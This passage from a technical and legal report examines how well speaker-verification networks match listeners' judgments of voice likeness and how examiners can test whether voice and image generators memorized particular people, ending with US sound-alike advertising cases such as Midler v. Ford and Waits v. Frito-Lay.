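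The noise ceiling is the most variation that a model could account for despite this. To estimate it, Tang and Groh split the listeners at random into two halves, computed the share of "same" answers for every pair in each half, and correlated the two sets of shares. The correlation was about 0.544. Half a panel gives noisier results than a whole one, so they corrected for its size with the Spearman-Brown formula:

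reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 1.088 / 1.544 ≈ 0.705

A perfect model would therefore account for 70.5% of the variation. Resemblyzer accounts for 43.0%, which is 61% of that maximum. Listeners largely agree on the remaining 39%, but the network doesn't capture it. More answers per pair would raise the maximum, so the 61% figure depends on this panel.

Individual listeners also predict a panel's judgment imperfectly, with the average listener agreeing with the majority of the others on 73% of pairs. With a suitable cutoff, Resemblyzer agreed with the majority on 79% of pairs, a higher rate than 72% of the listeners achieved. A network can therefore be a reasonable substitute for one listener even if it can't replace a panel.

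### What happens to thresholds set on real speech

Most published thresholds come from genuine recordings. Tang and Groh tested whether the relationship between scores and listeners' answers also holds for synthetic speech. Using only the 900 genuine pairs, they fitted a straight line that predicts the share of "same" answers from the score, then applied it to the 8,900 pairs that included a clone or a blend. For all eleven models, the line was steeper than one fitted on the synthetic pairs. For the six speaker-verification networks, it was 1.13 to 1.64 times as steep. At high scores, listeners therefore said "same" less often than the line predicted.

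Here are two invented lines that differ by about as much as Resemblyzer's:

genuine speech: share of "same" answers = 0.20 + 0.80 × score

synthetic speech: share of "same" answers = 0.24 + 0.62 × score

Suppose a developer wants to block any voice that at least 68% of listeners would take for the reference speaker. On genuine speech, the cutoff would be a score of 0.60. But only about 61% of listeners would take a synthetic voice with that score for the speaker, and a synthetic voice would need about 0.71 to reach 68%. The 0.60 cutoff would therefore also block synthetic voices scoring between 0.60 and about 0.71, which fool fewer listeners than the developer intended.

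A cutoff set on real speech can be too low for predicting what listeners will hear but too high for catching copies, as Kato's strict one was when it missed most clones. In VIPBench, the equal error rates of the four best verifiers rose from 1.5–1.9% on genuine pairs to 3.0–4.6% on pairs with a clone, even with a cutoff chosen separately for each set. A developer who cares about both uses needs two cutoffs, each tested on synthetic speech.

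The size of the correction is uncertain. Blends make up 8,100 of the 8,900 synthetic pairs, and one company's system produced them all. Tang and Groh repeated the test with another system, CosyVoice 2, on 60 pairs from ten new speakers. The six verification networks again had steeper lines for genuine speech, but the sample was too small to rule out equal slopes.

### Why agreement can look better than it is

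On the genuine pairs alone, the correlation between the six verification networks and listeners was 0.83 to 0.86. That sounds like excellent agreement, but a network can achieve it without judging likeness at all well. Take these invented results:

| Pair | Score | "Same" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker, pair 1 | 0.70 | 90% |
| Same speaker, pair 2 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Same speaker, pair 3 | 0.80 | 75% |
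| Different speakers, pair 1 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Different speakers, pair 2 | 0.15 | 10% |
| Different speakers, pair 3 | 0.20 | 25% |

Across all six pairs the correlation is 0.86, because both the network and the listeners separate same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs. But within each group of three, the correlation is −0.5, so the network's scores would be misleading for deciding which of the three strangers sounds most like the reference speaker.

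Tang and Groh's correlations also drop within each type of pair, though not as far:

| | All genuine pairs | Two recordings of one speaker | Genuine recording and clone | Two different speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblyzer | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| TitaNet | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Highest possible, given noise | – | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

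Some drop is inevitable because correlations shrink when values cover a narrower range. The last row, the square root of the reliability for each type, shows that noise isn't the main reason for the drop. Listeners agreed well about which different speakers sounded alike, so a perfect model could have reached 0.92 on those pairs.

The ratings in *VoxSim* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024) have the same problem. Twelve people rated about 41,600 pairs of celebrity recordings on a six-point scale from "definitely different speakers" to "definitely the same speaker". ECAPA-TDNN's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the ratings on the test pairs. But Chen and colleagues calculated that a rule giving every same-speaker pair a 1 and every different-speaker pair a 0 reaches 0.715 across the whole collection. That rule gives a near-perfect sound-alike the same score as a stranger with a completely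 different voice.

The relevant correlation depends on the complaint. It is the one for different speakers if a film star objects to a hired actor's voice, and the one for genuine recordings and clones if someone suspects that a company cloned her voice.

### Why better verifiers don't judge likeness better

To study likeness on its own, Chen and colleagues kept only the 16,905 different-speaker pairs from VoxSim. They trained each of five network designs with each of seven losses, which gives the 35 conditions mentioned earlier, and repeated each condition three times. The overall rank correlation between equal error rate and agreement with listeners was +0.07. Within single designs, it ranged from −0.68 to +0.61, with no consistent pattern.

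Networks that spread their speakers over fewer directions tended to agree better with listeners, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between the effective number of directions and agreement. The effective number need not be whole; if the variances along four directions were 6, 2, 1 and 1, it would be 10²/(36 + 4 + 1 + 1), or about 2.4.

These are the results for ECAPA-TDNN:

| Training loss | Equal error rate | Agreement with listeners | Effective directions |
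|---|---|---|---|
| Angular Prototypical | 1.47% | 0.41 | 33 |
| Prototypical | 1.92% | 0.40 | 27 |
| SupCon | 5.59% | 0.30 | 34 |
| GE2E | 1.59% | 0.28 | 41 |
| Classification without a margin | 2.10% | 0.21 | 59 |
| AAM-Softmax | 1.47% | 0.11 | 75 |
| AM-Softmax | 1.62% | 0.08 | 98 |

In all five designs, the two prototypical losses did best and AM-Softmax did worst. A likely reason is that AM-Softmax's margin pushes different speakers apart whether or not they sound alike, so the small differences between their scores are a weak measure of how similar they sound.

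Tang and Groh's results fit this pattern. Resemblyzer, which uses GE2E, was the worst of their six verifiers on genuine pairs (equal error rate 12.0%), but its scores best matched listeners' judgments of which different speakers sounded alike (rank correlation 0.54). ECAPA-TDNN, trained with AAM-Softmax, had an equal error rate of 1.6% but a rank correlation of 0.34. The two networks differ in more than their loss function, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Chen's controlled one.

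Chen and colleagues then forced the networks to use fewer directions by shortening the embedding. With AM-Softmax, the loss that had agreed least with listeners, the effect was dramatic:

| Numbers in the embedding | Effective directions | Agreement with listeners | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 102 | 0.08 | 1.6% |
| 192 (the usual length) | 98 | 0.08 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 24 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
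| 10 | 5.4 | 0.50 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 20.5% |

Chen and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which a few dimensions were enough to describe how similar people find voices. An embedding of three numbers can capture only broad differences, so two people who sound broadly alike get similar embeddings. That matches listeners' impressions but makes verification less accurate, because verification depends on small differences between similar voices. The shortened network was about as bad at verification as the raters in VoxSim, who had an average equal error rate of 17.7%.

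The agreement of 0.74 should be read with some caution. With only one and a half effective directions, the network may mostly be separating high voices from low ones, or men from women. Scores based on that could match ratings across a varied set of speakers without helping to tell two similar actresses apart.

A less drastic option is to train a network on listeners' ratings. When Ahn and colleagues did this with ECAPA-TDNN, its rank correlation with listeners on their test pairs rose from 0.76 to 0.83. Part of that agreement is still easy to achieve because some of the pairs are two recordings of the same speaker. Training on ratings of genuine speech also helped on a separate collection that included synthetic speech, where the correlation for a WavLM-based network rose from 0.44 to 0.57. An examiner could use such a network to assess likeness and keep an ordinary verifier to assess identity.

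### Whether larger speech models do better

A large model trained on a lot of speech might learn to judge likeness without any ratings. In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) compared 43 models with people's ratings of how alike different speakers sound. Most were built to recognize or produce speech. The speakers were 100 Japanese men and women and 52 women speaking English. Both speakers in each pair were the same sex, so a model couldn't do well just by separating men from women.

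The models' scores agreed only partly with listeners' judgments, and the level of agreement varied widely between models. It was high at most layers of WavLM and lower for the speech generator Qwen3-TTS. Among the speech models, larger ones tended to show less agreement, and more training data made no clear difference. Agreement was lower for decoders, the parts of models that produce output, than for encoders, which analyse the input. It also tended to fall in deeper layers. Additional training for speech recognition made this drop larger, probably because transcribing words requires little information about the speaker's voice.

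The choice of layer mattered in VIPBench too. XLS-R, a multilingual model, had a correlation with listeners of 0.47 at an early layer and 0.03 at its last. The studies' findings on training methods are harder to reconcile. Kishi and colleagues found that models trained with labels, such as speech recognizers, tended to agree more with listeners than models trained on unlabelled audio. But Whisper, the only speech recognizer that Tang and Groh tested, came last by a wide margin. Using any of these models to judge likeness would be unwise without checking the particular model and layer against listeners.

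### High score, but listeners hear two people

Scores and listeners can disagree when a clone reproduces the pitch and timbre of a voice but loses the accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. After adjusting for variation among each speaker's own recordings, they found that the accented clones were no further from their originals than the standard ones on five verification networks. But 67 listeners rated the accented clones as less similar to their originals than the standard clones. The listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the real speakers, especially when the speaker had an accent, so the systems had probably weakened the accents.

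Listeners find it hard to separate accent from identity even when asked to. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (Zhong, Ross and colleagues, 2026), people from Scotland and Australia rated imitations of speakers from their own region, scoring speaker and accent separately. The two ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71. The speaker ratings barely correlated with similarity scores from ECAPA-TDNN (−0.11) or a WavLM-based network (0.05). The study used only four speakers, and removing noise from the recordings may have affected the scores. Listeners also marked the syllables that sounded wrong, which can show whether the accent is what gives a clone away.

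A high score may also result from the developer training the generator to score well. *SwanVoice* (2026) describes a speech generator trained with a reward that was half based on speaker similarity, and the *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one rewarded for similarity as measured by a WavLM-based network.

If these checks don't explain the disagreement, both results may be right. A developer can copy someone's voice so badly that listeners don't recognize it. The score is still evidence of copying, but the listener study is evidence against the claim that people will mistake the voice for the real person's.

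| What to check | Result that would explain the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Score similar strangers with the same network | They score nearly as high |
| Score the voice against recordings that the system didn't copy | The score drops |
| Score it with a network that the developer didn't train against | The score becomes unremarkable |
| Play listeners two genuine recordings of the reference speaker from different days | They often reject those as well |
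| Play them clones of other people beside the originals | They reject most clones, perhaps because they sound artificial |
| Ask listeners who know the accent what sounds wrong | They point to the same sounds or the same intonation |
| Compare strangers with people who know the voice | Only the people who know it hear a different person |

### Low score, but listeners hear one person

Here the first causes to check are differences in noise, tone and length between the recordings. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that several entries in a 2023 speech-synthesis competition sounded cleaner than the recordings used to build them. A clean clone of a voice from a noisy phone call can score low just because of the difference in noise.

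The listeners may also rely on cues that the network doesn't capture. When Barrington and colleagues asked their listeners how they had decided, inflection and accent were among the most common answers. Embeddings mostly leave out changes in pitch, so a voice with the reference speaker's intonation could convince people and still score low.

Both results may again be right. If the voice belongs to a hired actor who sounds like the film star, a good verifier should give a low score, while many listeners may still think they hear the star. This combination supports her complaint about likeness but not a claim that the developer used her recordings.

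| What to check | Result that would explain the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Match the length, noise and tone of the recordings | The score rises |
| Score known clones from the same system against the people they copy | They score low as well |
| Find out whether the developer trained the voice to avoid a match | Other networks give higher scores |
| Compare the durations of sounds and pauses, and the intonation | They match the reference speaker closely |
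| Play listeners similar strangers with the same accent | They accept those too |
| Separate listeners who had heard about the dispute | Only they hear the reference speaker |
| Score the voice against the actor whom the developer says it hired | It matches the actor much better |

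## Testing whether a model has memorized a person

A generated voice can score close to the reference speaker and convince most listeners that it is the same person, even if the developer never used a recording of that speaker. Showing that a model learned someone's voice from its training data, as the broadcaster David Greene alleges about NotebookLM's host, requires different tests. Researchers developed most of these tests on faces.

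### Copying a recording and learning a voice

For image generators, *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) gives the standard definition of memorization, which is the reproduction of near-identical training images. An output *x* counts as memorized if its distance to at least one training image *x*ᵢ is below some small limit *ε*:

minᵢ distance(*x*, *x*ᵢ) < *ε*

This definition, sample memorization, misses most of what a person would complain about. Suppose the model trained on the little-known narrator's audiobooks says "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" in her voice. She never recorded that sentence, and even her closest recording has different words and a different length, so the output counts as new. A looser limit doesn't help, because another narrator's recording of a similar sentence may be closer to the output than any of hers. To detect identity memorization, an examiner has to compare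 the voices rather than the recordings.

Images have a milder version of this problem. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) describe outputs that copy the layout of a training image but change its colours or textures, so they are far from the original when measured pixel by pixel. Instead of measuring distance, they propose counting the independent ways the model can vary an output. If there are none, the model can only reproduce the training image exactly. A low number means some features are fixed and others are free. By analogy, a model that has learned a voice keeps the timbre fixed and varies the words.

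Ross and colleagues also separate memorization caused by overfitting from memorization caused by the data. In the second kind, the data leaves little room for variation, as when a prompt gives the title of one famous artwork. A person's name works similarly. The correct response to "Jodie Foster" is her face, so a model can memorize her without overfitting. The usual check for overfitting, which compares how well a model fits its training data with how well it fits other data, wouldn't detect this.

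### Why resemblance isn't enough

Memorization and resemblance can each occur without the other. The cases from the start of this report, with a few additions, fill all four combinations:

| | The output resembles the person | The output doesn't resemble the person |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorized the person | The narrator's stock voice | A different stock voice from the same product |
| The model didn't memorize the person | The neighbour's clone, the film star's sound-alike, or a coincidence | An unrelated voice |

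A clone made from a prompt can score as high as a memorized voice, and so can a well-chosen sound-alike. Suppose 30% of memorized voices score about 0.75 against the person they came from, and 25% of actors hired to sound like that person do too. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.25, or 1.2, which is almost no evidence of memorization. If 0.2% of randomly chosen voices score about 0.75, the ratio against a random voice is 150, but that ratio matters only if the developer claims to have picked the voice at random.

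Yu, Mallick and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty in *GenEAva*, a study of cartoon avatars. They trained the image model SDXL further on 1,080 photographs of facial expressions, then used it to generate 13,230 faces. They compared each generated face with the most similar face in those photographs and the most similar among 10,177 people in CelebA, a celebrity dataset that they say was part of SDXL's original training data. No pair reached a similarity of 0.68, their cutoff for counting two faces as the same person. The average similarity to the closest face was 0.39 for the photographs and 0.47 for CelebA.

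Five people then looked at 50 pairs from each comparison. Each judged between one and five pairs to show the same person, and all of those came from CelebA. Yu and colleagues suggest that SDXL's original training data may have included these celebrities too often. But the closest match among 10,177 faces will usually be more similar than the closest among about a thousand, even if the model has memorized nobody. Both explanations fit the scores and the viewers' answers. The prompts also described people by age, sex and race without naming them, so the result doesn't show what the model would produce if given a celebrity's name.

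### Finding training identities in generated faces

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Person (Probably) Exists* that generated faces can reveal who was in the training data, even to someone who has none of the training photographs. They used generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators of the time, which produce random faces without a prompt.

They first trained a generator on photographs of a known group of people. Using different photographs, they trained a classifier to recognize 8,631 people, including everyone in that group. They then generated about 17,000 faces, two for each person on the classifier's list, and had the classifier assign each face to the closest person. Anyone who came up more than 20 times, or ten times the average, was flagged as a likely member of the training set. The percentages they report for one generator, StyleGAN, correspond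 to these counts:

| People in the training set | People flagged | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69 | 17 |
| 111 | 59 | 41 |
| 220 | 49 | 37 |
| 440 | 28 | 12 |
| 880 | 21 | 3 |

With 880 people in the training set, the test did about as well as random guessing, which would get about two of 21 right. Adding people made each one harder to detect, even though the number of photographs per person stayed at roughly 350.

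A large training set doesn't protect people who appear in it unusually often. Webster and colleagues trained another generator on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. The test flagged 32 people, 18 of them from the group with 300 photographs each. Random guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time.

With 111 people in the training set, the test flagged 59 people, 18 of whom were not in the set. The generator repeatedly produced faces that the classifier labeled as theirs, so even a resemblance that recurs across many outputs can be a coincidence.

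### How many pictures a model needs

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) later studied how often someone has to appear in an image model's training data before the model can imitate them. They used versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data is public, and chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some of whom appeared in the data far more often than others.

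To count someone's pictures, they searched the captions for the name and used face recognition to discard pictures of other people. The filtering mattered because, on average, only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person or an artist's style actually showed that person or style. They then generated 1,000 images per person and measured their average similarity to that person's training pictures. They ranked the people by number of pictures and used a statistical method to find where the similarity jumped.

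For celebrities, the jump came at 364 images in two versions of the model and at 527 in a third. For politicians, it came at 234 and 369. Politicians may need fewer because more of their images show them alone. The published version of the study, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), covered four models and put the threshold for faces and art styles between 200 and 700 images. The researchers also trained models on new subjects with varying numbers of images, and the resulting thresholds were within about 10% of their estimates.

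Such a threshold describes a group, and individuals can differ widely from it. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, well below the threshold, but the model imitated her much better than people with similar counts. Another 12,177 pictures were filed under "Thandie Newton". Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures, but the model imitated her poorly, perhaps because only six showed her alone. A developer therefore can't show that a model is unable to produce someone just by counting the pictures under one spelling of their name.

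The threshold also applies only to a model's original training. Verma and colleagues point out that other methods can teach a finished model to reproduce a new person from a handful of pictures. The threshold is a count of pictures, so it can't be converted into hours of speech.

### Testing a model with only a name

NAMESAKES, the face study by Alper and colleagues, tests whether a model has learned a person by comparing the faces it draws for different names. If the model has learned the person, it should draw roughly the same face every time it receives their name, and that face should differ from the ones it draws for other names. Testing a particular name this way doesn't require a list of suspects and photographs of them, as Webster's test does, or the training data, as Verma's does.

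Alper and colleagues chose people from English Wikipedia so that the sample covered the whole range from world-famous to obscure. For each real name, they made up a similar one by replacing each part with the closest different name that began with the same letter, so that Katie Holmes became Kathie Holes. The models had presumably never learned a face for the made-up names. The test then has these steps:

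1. The model generates four images from the prompt "a picture of the person" followed by the name.
2. A face-recognition network called ArcFace turns each face into an embedding of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. Call these *e*₁ to *e*₄, and their average *ē*.
3. The dispersion *δ* measures how much the four faces differ from each other: *δ* = ¼ × Σ |*e*ᵢ − *ē*|².
4. The centroid similarity measures how close the name's average face is to that of any other name. It is the highest cosine similarity between *ē* and the averages for the other names.
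5. A regression combines the two numbers into a prediction of how closely the faces resemble the real person.

With four faces, the dispersion equals 0.75 × (1 − the average similarity between pairs). An average similarity of 0.70 gives a dispersion of 0.225, and an average of 0.20 gives 0.60. For the made-up names, one model's average dispersion was 0.58, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.23, so the model was drawing a different person almost every time.

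The second measure is needed because some models draw much the same face for everybody. Low dispersion alone would then look like memorization, but high centroid similarity would show that the face is generic.

To check the predictions, Alper and colleagues compared the generated faces with a real photograph of each person. They used the average cosine similarity, which they call reference similarity, as their measure of memorization. They trained the regression on people whose photographs they had, but it didn't use a photograph of the person being tested. They also tested whether the two measures could distinguish real names from made-up ones, which requires no photographs. They report the results of this test as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real name ranks above a randomly chosen made-up one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

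| Model | Variation in reference similarity explained by dispersion | By centroid similarity | By both | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 55% | 13% | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 29% | 17% | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Flux1-Dev | 22% | 15% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 14% | 19% | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The test worked best on SDXL-Base, where it correctly classified 90% of names in the more famous half. For the least famous tenth of names, it did about as well as guessing on all four models, which is what should happen if the models never learned those people.

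The differences between models partly reflect how much they memorized. For the actress Casey Wilson, the SDXL models reached a reference similarity above 0.37, while the Flux models stayed below 0.07 and drew generic faces. Some users speculate that Flux's developer removed names from the training captions. If they are right, testing with a person's name would find no match even if the model could still produce that person's face from another prompt.

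Reference similarity is an imperfect measure. When people rated how closely 100 faces generated by SDXL-Base resembled the real photographs, their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with reference similarity. The correlation was 0.74 for White faces but 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces, so the test may be less reliable for some groups. Two people can also share a name, like the basketball player and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. Alper and colleagues advise against relying on the test alone to decide whether a model has memorized a particular person.

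A similar test could work for speech models that accept written descriptions of a voice. An examiner would ask for a named person's voice several times, without supplying a recording, and compare the outputs using speaker embeddings instead of face embeddings. The test wouldn't work for models that need a voice prompt, because the prompt would make the outputs consistent. It would also fail for the narrator if her name never appeared alongside her recordings.

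### Comparing invented voices with training voices

Some speech systems are supposed to invent voices that belong to nobody, so their developers need to know whether a system is instead reproducing the voices it was trained on. In *Speaker Generation*, Stanton, Shannon and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to measure this for their system, TacoSpawn, which learns an embedding for every training speaker, fits a probability distribution to those embeddings, and draws new ones from it.

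The measure compares three typical distances: from a training speaker to the nearest other training speaker, from an invented voice to the nearest training speaker, and from an invented voice to the nearest other invented voice. According to *VoiceLens* (2023), all three should be about equal if the system works well. Here are three invented systems:

| Typical distance to the nearest neighbour | System A | System B | System C |
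|---|---|---|---|
| Between training speakers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| From invented voices to training speakers | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Between invented voices | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

System A generates varied new voices, system B generates slightly altered versions of training speakers' voices, and system C keeps producing the same new voice. The distance between training speakers is a useful baseline because it shows how close two different people's voices can be by chance in a group of that size.

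Stanton and colleagues synthesized speech for the training speakers as well as for the invented voices. Both sides of the comparison should be synthetic because the synthesizer changes the sound. In *PromptSpeaker* (2023), a real and a synthetic recording of one person were further apart than two synthetic recordings of that person. The study also generated voices from 20 written descriptions. Their distance to the nearest training speaker was greater than the distance between recordings of one speaker and less than the distance between two neighbouring speakers, but closer to the distance between neighbours. *PromptSpeaker* concludes that the voices were probably new.

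The median distance can miss a few copies. If 95 of 100 voices are new and five reproduce a training speaker, the median barely changes. *Eigenvoice Synthesis based on Model Editing for Speaker Generation* (2025) instead measures each invented voice's similarity to the closest of ten training speakers. For an older method used as a comparison, these similarities ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. The voices near 0.97 are worth investigating, whatever the average is.

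Another common measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the distribution of generated voices with that of the training voices, so a system that memorized every training speaker would score extremely well. For this reason, *VoxGenesis* (2024) also had 20 listeners compare generated voices with the three most similar training clips. Listeners can catch copies that the Fréchet distance doesn't reveal, but they can't tell a copy from a coincidental resemblance.

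### Speaker-level membership tests

All of those comparisons require recordings of the training speakers, which an outsider rarely has. In a membership test, the examiner instead tries to infer from a model's behaviour whether particular data was in its training set. *SLMIA-SR* (2023), which tests speaker-recognition networks, defines the speaker-level version as testing whether any recording of a person was in the training data. The examiner's own recordings of that person don't have to be among those used in training.

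Cai and colleagues designed such a test for speech generators. The examiner gives the model a recording of the person as the voice prompt, along with its transcript, so that the model tries to reproduce the recording. After doing this for several recordings, the examiner joins the originals into one clip and the outputs into another, then computes the cosine similarity between the two clips' speaker embeddings. Joining the audio worked better than averaging separate embeddings, especially for the model on which the test was weakest.

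A voice-cloning model can copy the voice in almost anyone's prompt, so the test depends on the score being slightly higher for people in the training data. In one experiment, the average difference was 0.041 for men and 0.034 for women. These differences are only about a third of the gap between the two published scores for Qwen3-TTS, so a score from one paper can't be used as the baseline for a membership test on another model.

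Cai and colleagues fine-tuned three existing speech models on several thousand recordings. Under these controlled conditions, the small difference was enough to distinguish people in the fine-tuning set from people outside it, with an AUC ranging from 0.841 to nearly 1. For one model, CosyVoice2, they also varied the number of recordings per person. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders' samples, the test identified about 47% of training speakers' samples with one recording per person, 82% with three and 95% with seven to nine.

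These results may not apply to a large commercial model. Fewer than 50 people supplied the additional training data for each model, so each person contributed more than 60 recordings on average. A model trained on many thousands of speakers may retain much less about each one, as Webster's generators did. The 1% figure comes from repeated tests on at most a few dozen outsiders, so it is a weak estimate of how often the test would wrongly flag a stranger. Since Cai and colleagues drew the test recordings at random from the training speakers' collections, some may also have been in the training set, which would have made the test easier.

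The threshold has to come from people who are known to be absent from the training data but otherwise resemble the people being tested. *GenAI Confessions* (2025), a membership study of image generators, paired 74 images that Stable Diffusion appeared to have memorized with images that another AI system generated from the same captions. The pairs match in subject matter, but all the comparison images are synthetic, so a test might succeed partly by telling AI-generated images from other images. For a voice, the comparison group should be real people with similar accents and recording quality.

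Cai and colleagues also built a test for whether a specific recording was in the training set. It aligns the output with the recording moment by moment and checks whether details such as pauses and changes in pitch match. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90, and the test still worked when the model had been trained on every speaker but only some of the recordings. It can therefore support a claim that a developer used a particular recording, such as a leaked voice message.

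Sample and identity memorization seem to depend on different parts of a model. CosyVoice2 has a language model, which chooses a sequence of sound units, and an acoustic decoder, which turns them into sound. When Cai and colleagues trained only the decoder further, the speaker-level test remained almost perfect, while the AUC for individual recordings fell from 0.896 to 0.685. When they trained only the language model, the AUC was 0.728 for speakers and 0.818 for recordings.

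It is unclear whether models are more likely to memorize ordinary or distinctive people. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), an image model reproduced training images with common features earlier in its training than images with unusual features. However, Cai's speaker-level test worked better on a collection of British regional accents than on a more general collection, possibly because distinctive speakers have a more detectable effect on the model. Both results may be right, since the first concerns copies of whole images and the second concerns voices.

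A model may not memorize a voice it was trained on, so a negative result doesn't show that the developer never used someone's recordings. Cai and colleagues also trained CosyVoice2 with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds noise. Both tests then did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.54, although the speakers' recordings were still in the training data. This kind of training usually makes the generated speech worse.

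### Making a model unable to produce someone

If a model can reproduce a person who objects, the developer could retrain it without their recordings. This is expensive, and it doesn't stop a voice-cloning model from copying their voice from a prompt. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prevent models from reproducing chosen speakers, which they call speaker unlearning.

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) trains a speech model further so that it produces random voices when given a blocked speaker's recordings, but still copies everyone else. The voices need to vary because always using the same substitute would give the blocked speaker a recognizable stand-in. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, avoid retraining. Their method, TruS, changes the model's internal activity while it generates speech, to suppress the speaker's identity but keep features such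 as rhythm and emotion. They report that it works even for people who weren't in the training data.

Success has to be measured on both blocked and unblocked speakers. The model's attempts to copy a blocked speaker should be no more similar to her voice than an unrelated voice is, and its copies of other people should remain as accurate and intelligible as before. A similarity score just below a matching threshold isn't enough, since listeners may still recognize her. The unblocked speakers tested should include people who sound like her, since an overly broad block is most likely to harm them. If the method is meant to produce random voices, the dispersion measure from NAMESAKES could show whether they vary. Alper and colleagues suggest evaluating unlearning as a future use of their test.

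A model may retain what it learned about a person's voice even after a developer successfully blocks it. TruS can suppress the voice of someone the model never trained on, so it must be controlling the output rather than deleting a memory. An examiner who tests a product after the developer has blocked the complainant's voice may find no sign of memorization, even if the original model had memorized it.

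### Evidence that a developer used someone's recordings

The most direct evidence is the training data, or records of what went into it. As Thandiwe Newton's case shows, a search has to include other names and spellings. Speech data may have no names, so an examiner should also search by voice, using speaker embeddings to find likely recordings and then listening to them. The search may be incomplete if the dataset is made of web links, because links stop working over time. Verma and colleagues could download only 74% of the pictures they looked for. Finding the person's recordings proves that the developer had them in the dataset, but not that the model memorized the person's voice.

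If the records aren't available, prompting the model with only a person's name can provide strong evidence of memorization. The examiner first has to rule out that the product looked her up online or that the developer supplied a stored recording. If the model repeatedly produces her actual voice or face from her name alone, but not from similar made-up names, it must have learned the connection somewhere. The result still doesn't show which recordings the developer used, because the model could have learned her voice from someone else's copies or from imitations labelled with her name.

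The best test of whether her recordings made a difference is to train the same model with and without them. Verma and colleagues call this the ideal experiment for images. They estimate that finding one person's threshold this way could cost about $10 million if 100,000 pictures were available. The test costs much less if the developer only trained an existing model further, as companies often do to create particular voices.

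Suppose a developer repeats that additional training six times, three times with the complainant's recordings and three times without. An examiner then has each model copy her voice from the same prompts and scores the results:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with her recordings | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Trained without them | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Models trained without her recordings still score about 0.71, because they can copy her from the prompt. Training on her recordings adds about 0.05 to the score. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, so if her recordings made no difference, the three models trained on them would have the three highest scores only one time in 20. More runs would make the result more convincing.

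This experiment shows how her recordings would affect such a model, but not whether the product was trained on them. To test that, the examiner can give the product the same prompts and see which group its score falls into. A score of 0.76 would suggest that the developer used her recordings, if the product otherwise matches the experimental models. If the original model is public, an outsider can attempt a rougher test by comparing how much the additional training raised her score with how much it raised the scores of similar people known to be absent from the data.

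## Applying legal tests of identifiability

Many of the laws that protect a person's voice depend on whether people would recognize that person in the output, so proof that a developer trained on someone's recordings doesn't settle whether that person has a legal claim. The laws differ on whose perception counts, how close the likeness must be, whether the developer's intent or knowledge matters, and what proof a court will accept. American judges answered many of these questions in advertising disputes long before voice cloning was possible.

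### Sound-alikes in advertisements

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted popular songs of the seventies for a series of Ford commercials. It tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes for the ten it couldn't get. When Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down, it hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible.

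In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge Noonan (1988) held that advertisers break California law when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He did not hold that every vocal imitation in advertising is unlawful. Ford's advertising agency had licensed the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture, so the dispute was only about her voice. Midler eventually won $400,000 from the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

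Midler's case got to trial on informal evidence. People had told her that the commercial sounded exactly like her record, Hedwig's friends had thought it was Midler, and a manager in the entertainment business swore that he had too. Judge Noonan also asked why the agency had approached Midler if her voice was of no value to it, which means that an offer can help the case of the person who rejected it.

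Tom Waits, a singer with a raspy, gravelly voice, had publicly refused to do commercials. In 1988 a radio commercial for Doritos echoed the wordplay of one of his songs. It was sung by Stephen Carter, who had perfected an imitation of Waits over ten years of performing his songs. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he probably sounded too much like Waits to get the job. The agency's producer also recorded a version with another singer, but the client chose Carter's. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice, and Judge Boochever (1992) upheld both awards in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.*

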